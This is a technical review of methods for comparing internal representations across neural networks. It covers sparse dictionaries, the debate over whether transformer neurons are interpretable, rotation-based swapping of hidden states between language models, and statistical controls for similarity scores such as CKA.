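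In the deep layers of image networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds, dictionary features also matched better across networks than units did. Linear regression between networks improved only when dictionary features from one were used to predict the original units of the other. Using dictionary features as predictors also improved predictions of human brain responses to photographs. These results suggest that comparing units or using linear fits can understate how much two networks share. The evidence is strongest in the artificial task, where the researchers knew the true features and could confirm that the dictionaries mostly recovered them.

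### How far to trust a dictionary

Features in a dictionary can look meaningful even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on versions with random weights. In many settings, common quality measures and automatic explanations did not distinguish the two. A random network can preserve some of the regularities in text, much as untrained image networks preserved regularities in photographs. A match between interpretable features in two networks is therefore stronger evidence of shared learning if features in untrained copies match less well.

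Matching large dictionaries is also difficult because each can contain thousands of features. Hebart and colleagues describe work by Thasarathan and colleagues, who trained a sparse autoencoder jointly on a small set of vision models to find a common set of directions. Joint training removes the need to match features afterwards, but the method itself imposes some sharing. A feature in a joint dictionary might be active almost only in one network, so evidence that it is shared has to come from how strongly it activates in each network for the same inputs.

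Comparisons between separately trained dictionaries depend partly on the training seeds, because a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights and two runs on the same network may not find the same directions. If two dictionaries for the same network share only 60% of their features, a 50% match between different networks would be close to the most one could expect. The same 50% match would indicate a real difference between the networks if dictionaries for one network matched almost perfectly.

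### The 2026 case for neurons

Sparse dictionaries became popular because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that this impression was largely mistaken. Their claims are mostly about the hidden units of a transformer's MLP layers, where the nonlinearity privileges the axes, rather than the coordinates of the residual stream. Each hidden unit adds one fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream.

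The debate began in October with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata revisited InceptionV1, the image classifier that had supplied well-known examples of neurons with several unrelated meanings. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with the same size and data but later improvements in architecture, and found 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

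Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two figures come from different models, tools and definitions, so the difference can't be attributed to the networks alone. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

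A technical paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does. From a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's activations from the description undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

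Such results need a comparison with random directions to show that neurons are a better basis than other axes, and Tigges and colleagues include one. As a rough estimate of the effect of sparsity, suppose a token activates 7.8% of a wide layer's neurons and leaves the others at zero. Keeping the strongest 7.8% of the coordinates then loses nothing. A random rotation spreads the activations over all the axes in an approximately normal distribution, and the strongest 7.8% of the new coordinates carry only about 38% of the squared length. Squared length is not the same as loss, but the calculation shows how much less sparse a rotation can make the activations.

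### Judging neurons by their output

In work from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer another reason why neurons may have looked confusing. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what a neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two questions with little in common, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. Across the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

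They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This result concerns directions in the residual stream, which the layers of one model share. It does not imply that individual coordinates of the residual stream have meanings, or that two models use the same directions.

Correlating activations between networks tests whether two neurons respond to the same inputs, not whether they have the same effect on outputs. Two neurons that both promote "John", one in texts about software and the other in religious texts, would hardly correlate.

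In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods.

### Why the residual stream may be different

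Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons of a typical well-trained transformer that uses most of its capacity. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression more because every layer reads from it and writes to it. Superposition everywhere would also cause too much interference between features, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. As further evidence, Linsefors cites results from dividing a model's weights into components, where the MLPs had fewer active components than neurons.

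If this is right, the best unit of comparison depends on the layer. Researchers could compare MLPs neuron by neuron, but would need dictionaries or whole subspaces for the residual stream. They would also learn little about an MLP's neurons from testing its outputs, because those outputs are already vectors in the residual stream.

*Bag of Dims* argues for using residual coordinates and describes a feature by its pattern of positive and negative signs across them. For up to 20% of features, the output vector of a single MLP neuron matched the feature's sign on more than 70% of the coordinates, compared with none in random controls.

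Agreement between signs does not by itself show that the coordinates are special. On randomly chosen axes, two vectors θ degrees apart have the same sign on an average fraction 1 − θ/180 of the coordinates, so two vectors 54 degrees apart agree on about 70% of their signs in almost any basis. Applying the same random rotation to the features and the neurons' outputs, then counting the matches again, would show whether the original coordinates are special.

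### Replies from sceptics

The Goodfire sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured the smallest share of each model's neurons that kept the increase in loss to 2.9%. The share fell as models got larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons needed per token rose with model size in all four families of dense models, which do not use experts.

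| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are consistent with most neurons having one main function. But they suggest that fully explaining a single prediction would require describing more neurons as models grow, even if each neuron were easy to describe.

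The Goodfire figure also depends on which neurons are counted. The experiment kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but it also kept all of a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the experiment kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

Routing can make expert neurons look selective, too, because each expert receives tokens the router has already sorted. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. This may not hold for the model Goodfire studied, since its routing depends much less on which token it receives.

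Other critics questioned how much the essay changes, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which cites a report by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still not understood. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

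Hilton's figure and the estimate of 90% could both be roughly right, because someone could know each neuron's main function without knowing how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody can tell whether the methods work on company models with undisclosed architectures, though at least some of the work should transfer.

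### Interpretable neurons need not be shared

A network could have clear neurons that have no counterparts in other networks. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* correlated every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models with different random seeds, over 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of the neurons were universal, meaning that they had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs. This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Yamins and Nayebi's theory, which predicts shared axes in these layers, unless the models need only a small part of their neurons.

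Some of the missing matches could arise because one network divides the same material more finely than another. Suppose a small image network has a neuron that is active for all cars, which appear in 10% of the photographs. A larger network has ten neurons for ten kinds of car, each active for 1% of the photographs. The general neuron correlates with each specific one at only 0.30, although the sum of the ten reproduces it exactly. The general neuron cannot be used to recover any of the specific ones. A regression restricted to a few neurons at a time would detect this sharing and, unlike an unrestricted linear map, would still depend on the native axes.

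## Moving activations between language models by rotation

A more direct test of shared representations than a similarity score is to replace one network's activations with another's and see whether the first network still works. Researchers did this with language models in November 2026, converting the activations with little more than a rotation.

### From similar to interchangeable

The experiment tests an idea from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Under the hypothesis, images and texts are like those shadows, and a capable enough model of either should recover the reality that produced them.

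"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" drew its main evidence from a score that measures how much an input's nearest neighbours in one activation space overlap with its nearest neighbours in another. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. With captioned images from Wikipedia, better language models also agreed more with vision models. A recalibrated test has since cast doubt on similar trends in whole-layer scores.

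Even a very high linear CKA between two networks does not show that one can use the other's activations. Two networks can score above 0.9 when they share only one large component. If the later layers of one network compute the output from a small component that the other network lacks, the other network's activations will not contain the information those layers need.

Model stitching directly tests whether one model can use another's activations, but it usually trains a connecting layer, and a flexible layer can make very different representations compatible. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) show that similarity always depends on which maps between representations are allowed, and that stitching can work in only one direction. A layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself can serve as the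 connection, but the output may lack information that the input had.

### Swapping one hidden state

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) maps hidden states from one language model, the donor, to another, the recipient, using only a rotation, one overall scale and a shift of the mean. A hidden state here is the activation vector at one layer for one token. The paper tests the mapping on factual recall. A recipient that reads "The capital of Germany is" answers "Berlin". If the donor's mapped hidden state for "France" replaces the recipient's own state for "Germany", the recipient should answer "Paris".

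The swap happens at the last token of the subject. Earlier research suggests that the early and middle layers build a "key" there, which later layers use to look up the answer. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run both models on the same facts and record each model's hidden state at the last token of the subject.
2. Subtract each model's mean state, then fit the rotation and the scale.
3. Convert the donor's state for a new subject and put it in place of the recipient's state for a different subject.
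4. Let the recipient finish the sentence, and count a success if it gives the answer for the donor's subject.

Let Z_A and Z_B be the centred activation matrices of donor and recipient, with one row per subject, and let μ_A and μ_B be the means. The singular value decomposition Z_BᵀZ_A = UΣVᵀ gives the rotation R = UVᵀ, and a donor state z becomes

μ_B + sR(z − μ_A), where s = ‖Z_B‖/‖Z_A‖.

The scale s gives the converted states about the same overall spread as the recipient's own states. No step requires gradient descent. If the models differ in width, R maps between spaces of different dimension and cannot preserve every distance.

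Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs of models, drawn from 12 models in eight families with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. Their 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors. For each pair, they kept only the facts that both models recalled. They split these by subject and fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 training facts. They then chose the donor and recipient layers on a validation set and measured accuracy on the rest.

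The median success rate was 41%, with a range of 34% to 46%. Random rotations, rotations fitted to shuffled data and other controls reached at most 2.2% in any pair. Inserting the recipient's own state for the new subject succeeded 55% of the time, so even a perfect copy often fails. One likely reason is that the swap changes only one state, and other positions may already contain information about the original subject.

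The rotated state did between 60% and 93% as well as the recipient's own, depending on the pair. The highest figure was for Llama 3.1 8B as donor and Llama 3.2 3B as recipient, but these models did not learn independently, because Meta made the 3B model partly by pruning the 8B one. Belonging to the same family gave no general advantage, since the lowest figure was for two Qwen2.5 models. Direction also mattered in some pairs. Gemma 2 9B's rotated states did 88% as well as the 27B model's own, while the 27B model's rotated states did 74% as well as the 9B model's own.

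### Scale, whitening and components

Cheng and colleagues also compared their map with alternatives that treat scale differently or allow more than a rotation. The table shows how many pairs each alternative did significantly better or worse on than the plain rotation.

| Alternative map | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Whitened rotation | 2 | 13 | 5 |
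| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Trained neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Scale chosen by least squares | 0 | 7 | 13 |

The least-squares scale performed badly because it is too small. When two layers have the same width, it equals s multiplied by the Procrustes similarity of the two sets of states. With a similarity of 0.7, a converted state would lie 70% as far from the recipient's mean as one of the recipient's own typical states. It would then represent something between France and the average subject. The recipient's normalisation layers cannot correct this, because they rescale the whole vector, including the mean.

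Ridge regression has the same weakness, since it pulls uncertain predictions towards the mean. Rescaling its output removed most of its disadvantage. Overall scale therefore matters when a network uses the predicted activations, although CKA and most other similarity scores ignore it.

Differences in scale between directions seem to matter less. A rotation fitted to whitened states can match two models whose components differ in size, but it beat the plain rotation in only two pairs. The models' large components may already correspond well enough, or whitening may amplify small, noisy directions enough to cancel its benefit. The lack of significant differences in 13 pairs does not prove that the two maps are equally good.

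Truncation provides the most direct evidence about principal components. When Cheng and colleagues kept 256 components per model, the rotation retained a median 74% of its full accuracy, so much of the information the recipient model uses lies in a small, high-variance subspace. A rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 free parameters, compared with about 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions. The lost accuracy means that the discarded components also contribute, or that the two models split content differently between the kept and discarded components.

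The rotation's success does not mean that component 5 of one model corresponds to component 5 of the other, because the rotation can mix all 256 components. It would work equally well if the donor's second and third components lay at 45 degrees to the recipient's. Allowing only sign changes between components of the same rank would test whether individual components match.

Rotations also work in sequence. Converting a state from model A to model B and then to model C kept a median 99% of the accuracy of converting it directly from A to C. If each pair of models shared a different part of their geometry, the intermediate step would lose much more accuracy.

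### The same geometry on any axes

Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, took the experiment to mean that "neural networks are converging on the same neurons". The experiment cannot show this, because its result would be the same whatever the donor's axes were. Suppose we rotate all the donor's states by Q before fitting the map. Then Z_BᵀZ_A becomes Z_BᵀZ_AQᵀ, and the fitted rotation becomes RQᵀ. Applied to a rotated state Qz, this gives

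RQᵀQz = Rz,

which is the same converted state as before. A donor whose units closely matched the recipient's and one whose units were thoroughly mixed would get the same score.

Networks A and B would pass this test perfectly, even though they do not share axes. The swapped states also come from the residual stream, where de Varda and colleagues found only a small advantage for native axes over random ones. A swap that only reordered the donor's coordinates and changed their signs would test for shared axes. Cheng and colleagues provide evidence for the weaker claim that the states have similar geometry and the recipient can use it.

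### Familiar facts and chosen layers

The swaps use only facts that both models recall, so a failed swap is not due to missing knowledge. This selection also favours well-known subjects, which both models are likely to represent clearly. The median of 41% therefore does not measure how well obscure subjects would transfer.

The restriction also makes it harder to tell which model supplied the answer. The donor's state for "France" may already contain some information about Paris, in which case the swap partly transfers the answer instead of the key. Testing facts that only the recipient stores would help to distinguish the two. In a further test, rotated donor states recovered 18% of the recipient's "dark memories", the paper's term for facts that a model stores but fails to recall. The paper suggests that recall can fail because of a poor key, but the donor's states may have contained part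 of the answer here too.

Choosing the layers on a validation set keeps the selection from inflating the test accuracy, but the result applies only to the best pair of layers found, and other layers might transfer much less. The experiment also replaces only one state in short factual sentences. A rotation that transfers the identity of a country might not transfer a plan or an intermediate step in a proof.

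### Steering with rotated word vectors

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested rotations on a different task. For each word, they calculated the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. This direction is

v = Jᵀu,

where u is the word's output vector and J describes how small changes at that layer affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. They fitted a rotation between two models' vectors for 6,000 words, then used it to steer the recipient with vectors for 300 other words.

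Steering towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow therefore compared how the rotated vector and the recipient's own vector changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words. Across 56 pairings of models from different families, the rank correlation between the two sets of changes was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. Ridge regression reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation's correlations were about 92% as high. Rotations fitted to shuffled words produced no correlation.

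Here anisotropic scaling did help. A map that whitened the donor's vectors, rotated them and then gave them the recipient's variances reached 0.84 and 0.77, nearly matching ridge regression. This may differ from the result of Cheng and colleagues because small errors that would not change a single answer can still change a ranking of thousands of words.

Rotation also moved activations between language models and image classifiers not trained on text, but the transfer was much less complete. Vectors transferred in either direction raised the score of the intended word or class, but only 20% to 23% as much as the recipient's own vectors did. In the image classifiers, closely related classes shared about two-thirds of this effect, so much of the transferred information was about a general category.

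### When theory predicts a rotation

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) proves a version of the hypothesis for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These networks learn to give similar embeddings, or output vectors, to two related inputs, such as two captions of one photograph. Another term in the training objective stops them from giving every input the same embedding.

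The theorem assumes a finite set of world states, each of which appears as exactly one image and one text. An image encoder and a text encoder are then both functions of the world state. If their training pairs link the same states equally often, they minimise the same loss over the same set of functions. So if all the best solutions are rotations of one another, the two trained encoders differ only by a rotation. This conclusion holds only if training finds the exact optimum for the whole distribution of inputs.

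Balestriero and LeCun prove that the best solutions for JEPAs with whitened embeddings are unique up to rotation, provided there is an eigengap, as in the Davis–Kahan theorem. In the graph of how often training pairs link any two states, the eigenvalue of the k-th direction that an encoder with k embedding dimensions learns must be larger than the next eigenvalue. If two encoders are trained on pairs that link different states, their possible misalignment grows with the mismatch between their graphs and with the inverse of the gap.

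Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, points out that the gap disappears if both inputs in every pair show the same state. For example, with three equally likely states and a one-dimensional embedding, one encoder could assign the states the values 1.22, −1.22 and 0, and another 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Both embeddings are optimal because they have mean 0 and variance 1 and give paired inputs identical values. But they are uncorrelated, so no rotation can align them. The theorem therefore needs pairs that also link different but related states. Li adds that real captions do not meet the theorem's assumptions, because a caption describes only part of an image.

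Even where the theorem applies, it does not imply that the models share principal components. Whitened embeddings have equal variance in every direction, so PCA cannot determine their axes, just as it could not for networks A and B. In the text encoders that Balestriero and LeCun trained, variance did differ between components. After the best rotation, image and text embeddings correlated at 0.70 along the first component of the text embedding and at about 0.1 by the 60th. Balestriero and LeCun note that noise in low-variance directions could also produce this decline.

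The theorem also does not cover the language models in the swapping experiment. A model that predicts the next token scores each candidate by the inner product of a context vector and the token's output vector. Doubling one coordinate of every context vector and halving the same coordinate of every output vector leaves all the scores unchanged. Balestriero and LeCun show that the next-token objective determines the context vectors only up to an invertible linear map, which can change distances and angles.

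Murphy and Brostow offer a partial explanation of why rotations still work so well. Normalisation layers divide each vector by its length, and doubling one coordinate changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, which the next linear map cannot undo. Each model's function therefore fixes the angles in its own residual stream, but this does not make the angles in two models agree. In a small vision transformer, replacing normalisation with a function that acts on each coordinate separately did not reduce the rotation's performance relative to the best linear map. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models' angles agree because the models learn the same relations among concepts, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes.

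## Checks that a cross-network comparison needs

The swaps between language models tested whole hidden states. A claim about a single component needs further checks, because an analyst makes many choices when computing a score, and most of them can make a chance similarity look like a match.

### Separate inputs for each step

The analyst fits the components, then fits a mapping between the two networks, and finally scores the mapping. If every step uses the same inputs, chance patterns in that sample inflate the score. For example, consider a regression that predicts one component's scores from 100 components of an unrelated network. It explains about 20% of the variance (100/499) on the 500 inputs used to fit it, a correlation of 0.45, but none of the variance on new inputs.

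Chen and Bonner ran PCA on one set of photographs and tested their predictions on others. Matching dimensions also requires separate data for choosing the matches and testing them. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compared 32 runs of one model with different seeds. It used half of the objects to find each dimension's best counterpart in the other runs, then correlated the matched dimensions on the other half.

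The sets of inputs must also be independent. When de Varda and colleagues compared language models with brain recordings, they kept all the sentences of a passage in the same set. Neighbouring sentences share content, and fMRI signals change slowly, so splitting a passage would have leaked information between the sets. Choosing the layer, the number of components and the preprocessing can also lead to overfitting, so the analyst should settle these choices before looking at the final set.

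### Components that survive resampling

It makes sense to check that a component reappears in its own network on different inputs before looking for it in another network. The analyst can split the inputs in half, run PCA on each half and take the absolute cosine between the two versions of the component. A bootstrap repeats the comparison on many random resamples of the inputs. *Comparison of Canonical Correlation and Partial Least Squares analyses* (2021) compared components from a full sample with those from smaller subsamples. In simulated data whose variance fell steeply, the first seven components reproduced well. In other data, only the first two did, and only in subsamples of 250 or 500.

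Components with similar variances can rotate among themselves, so the cosine between matching components can be low even when the subspace they span is stable. Principal angles distinguish this rotation from a change in the subspace. Let V₁ and V₂ hold the same k components from each half, one per column. The singular values of V₁ᵀV₂ are the cosines of the k principal angles between the two subspaces. If the second and third components rotate by 45 degrees within their plane, each has a cosine of only 0.71 with its counterpart from the other half, but both principal angles are zero.

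*Neural FOXP2* (2026) combines the angles from B resamples of an r-dimensional subspace into one stability score,

1 − (1/B) Σ_b (1/r) Σᵢ sin θᵢ,

where the θᵢ are the angles between resample b and a reference. A plane with angles of 0 and 30 degrees in a single resample scores 0.75.

*Making brain-machine interfaces robust to future neural variability* (2016) compared neural activity on different days using only the smallest angle between subspaces. This test is lenient because two planes in three dimensions always share a line, so their smallest angle is zero even when they are perpendicular. Reporting every angle and comparing each with the angles between random subspaces is safer. *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024) did this for an original and a validation run. Its bound for random directions was larger than 137 of 156 angles for brain connectivity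 and 69 of 98 for genetics.

This calculation works only within one network, because directions in two different networks have no common axes. To compare two networks, the analyst can apply it to the lists of scores instead, and the resulting cosines are the canonical correlations.

Analysts can also split the units instead of the inputs. *Geometric Stability* (2026) found that stability under such splits can vary independently of similarity. A layer whose distances depend on one outlier coordinate would score poorly on this test, because only one half of the units can contain that coordinate.

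### One partner each, with a fixed sign

Comparing components by rank misses counterparts that have different ranks, so each component should be compared with all the leading components of the other network. The matching should also be one to one. Otherwise several components can be matched to the same one, as can happen with units. Suppose component 1 of network A correlates at 0.6 and 0.5 with components 1 and 2 of network B, while component 2 of A correlates with them at 0.5 and 0.1. If each component of A is matched to the one it correlates with most, both are matched to component 1 of B, and the average correlation is 0.55. The best one-to-one matching pairs component 1 of each network with component 2 of the other, for an average of 0.50.

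Hebart and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the assignment with the highest total correlation. That assignment may not pair every component with its best match, as with component 1 here. Anyone making a claim about one component should therefore also report its correlations with the other candidates.

PCA does not determine the sign of a component, so the matching has to count strong negative correlations as well as positive ones. Taking absolute values again at the scoring stage would inflate the similarity score, because even unrelated components have an average absolute correlation of about 0.08 with 100 inputs. If the analyst instead chooses each pair's sign on the matching inputs and keeps it on the scoring inputs, chance correlations average zero.

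### Untrained networks, other seeds and random axes

Untrained networks show how much similarity comes from the architecture and inputs alone, though the result depends on the measure. Hebart and colleagues found that untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise all had universality scores near the minimum. But in Chen and Bonner's study, untrained networks showed the strongest correlation between universality and brain similarity.

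A score also needs to be compared with a realistic maximum, which can be estimated by comparing two copies of one network trained from different random seeds. De Varda and colleagues, for example, found that two copies of Pythia matched only slightly better than different language models did, so the matches between different models were close to this maximum even though they look weak.

No such copy exists for a comparison between a vision model and a language model. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) instead used the similarity between pairs of vision models as the ceiling. Vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of that ceiling on CKA, but only 51% to 58% on RSA with rank correlations. They explain that CKA mostly reflects a few dominant directions, while their version of RSA depends on the full ordering of distances.

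A claim about axes also needs a random-rotation control. For principal components, the rotation has to come after PCA, because PCA would undo a rotation applied before it. The analyst can standardise the scores of, say, the first ten components, rotate them randomly among themselves and repeat the matching. The absolute correlation between a new axis and an old one averages about 0.25. If the rotated axes match the other network as well as the original components did, the networks may share the ten-dimensional subspace, but there is no evidence that they share its principal axes.

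### Chance similarity grows with width

Many similarity scores are well above zero even for unrelated networks. Let X and Y be n-by-d matrices of independent, normally distributed values with variance 1. Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n random products, and its square averages n, so the d² squared entries add up to about nd². In XᵀX, the d diagonal entries are each about n and contribute n²d to the sum of squares. The other entries contribute about nd². Linear CKA is therefore about

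nd² / (n²d + nd²) = d/(n + d).

With 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, two networks with nothing in common score 0.5. With 10,000 inputs they score 0.09.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a formula that predicts CKA for layers of different widths. For 1,024 inputs, it predicts that a random matrix with 1,024 columns will have a CKA of 0.07 with a random matrix of 10 columns and 0.71 with one of 250,000 columns. A researcher who compared one brain region with layers of increasing width could mistake this rise for better alignment.

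Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions than they have units, which lowers the chance level. If both networks have participation ratio D, the same calculation gives a chance level of about D/(n + D), where n is the number of inputs. For 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, the chance level is 0.80 if all directions have equal variance but 0.05 if D is 50.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that width also inflates the scores of networks that do share some structure. In one of their constructions, the true CKA can be 0.25, but the measured value approaches 1 as the layers widen with the number of inputs fixed. With 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, the measured value would be about 0.63.

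Chance affects other scores differently. Mean CCA between unrelated networks peaks when the width is close to the number of inputs, while rank-based RSA stays near zero. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" uses neighbour overlap, the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its k nearest in another. For unrelated networks, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01 at any width.

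### The best of many layers

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. The more pairs they try, the higher the best chance result. If M is the number of pairs and the chance scores have mean μ and a spread of about σ, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M),

where C is a constant. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for the smaller networks and 3.5 for the larger. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real difference is smaller, but it still favours deep networks.

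Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together with a permutation null:

1. Compute the number to be reported, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one network, using the same order for all its layers, and compute that number again.
3. Repeat the shuffle at least 200 times.
4. Pool the real value s with the shuffled ones and find the threshold τ at the 95th percentile.
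5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Shuffling the order of the inputs for one network preserves each network's width and eigenvalue spectrum but breaks the pairing between inputs. With 200 shuffles, there are 201 values, which are the 200 shuffled scores and the observed score s. The threshold τ is the 191st smallest of these. A score above the threshold is rescaled to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), so a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52 becomes 0.17, while a perfect score stays at 1. The p-value is the fraction of the 201 values that are at least as large as s, so its minimum is 1/201, or about 0.005.

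Each shuffled comparison must repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layer. In a simulation by Gröger and colleagues, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score still favoured deeper networks.

### Recalibrating the Platonic hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues applied this procedure to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images, as Huh and colleagues had. They then correlated each similarity score with the language models' ability. The Procrustes figures come from a subset of 48 pairs.

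| Score | Correlation with ability before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The apparent tendency for better language models to be globally more similar to vision models therefore largely disappears, although a correlation of 0.45 remains. All 204 pairs still score significantly above chance on both global and local similarity.

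Agreement between models on which inputs are neighbours still rose with model ability. A version of CKA that responds only to very short distances showed no such agreement, so the models seem to share neighbours but not the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call their revised claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbourhoods are not very local. Ten neighbours among 1,024 images are the nearest 1%, and with so few images, two models can share a neighbour because the set contains no closer match. When the researchers searched 15 million images, the overlap between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in searches of 1 million and 15 million images. Agreement between vision and language stayed stable only when the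 neighbourhood was kept at 1% of the images. The remaining agreement therefore seems to concern broad categories.

Koepke and colleagues compared a vision model and a language model on ImageNet photographs with long captions. The RSA correlation was 0.75 when they kept the three largest principal components of each model, and 0.55 when they kept all of them. Agreement between models of the same kind did not fall as smaller components were added, which is evidence that those components are not noise. Koepke and colleagues also argue this from the fact that each model's agreement with its own full representation kept rising, but noise would produce the same rise.

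### What shuffling cannot detect

A permutation null tests whether two networks respond to the same inputs in related ways, but the inputs can cause the relation. Suppose the inputs vary along ten independent directions, and two very wide, untrained networks with random linear weights process 1,000 of them. Both networks nearly preserve the distances between inputs, so their CKA is close to 1. Shuffling the order of one network's responses lowers it to about 10/1,010, or 0.01. The test correctly detects a strong relation, but that relation comes from the inputs rather than from anything the networks learned.

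Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found this effect in real image networks. They made two scrambled copies of a trained ResNet-18 by adding different random noise to each copy's weights. On 20 small photographs, the first layers of the two scrambled copies had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the original network and a version trained further on similar photographs.

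To correct for this, they compute a table of similarities between the raw images, subtract the part of each network's similarity table that the image table predicts, and compute CKA on what remains. This lowered the score to 0.43 for the scrambled networks and 0.72 for the trained ones. The correction can also remove something a network has learned, if it happens to follow the similarity between raw images.

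Random networks can also supply the null distribution. Cui and colleagues compared a ResNet trained on ImageNet with 50 trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many pairs were more similar than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, either 0% or 28% of the trained pairs passed this test with ordinary CKA, depending on how the researchers made the random networks. All of them passed with the corrected version. From the fifth block on, no more than 4% passed with either version.

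Gröger and colleagues report a test that seems to conflict with these results. They passed the same random noise inputs through unrelated random networks, and the calibrated CKA stayed at zero. Random noise has little structure for the networks to preserve, so the result probably does not extend to photographs.

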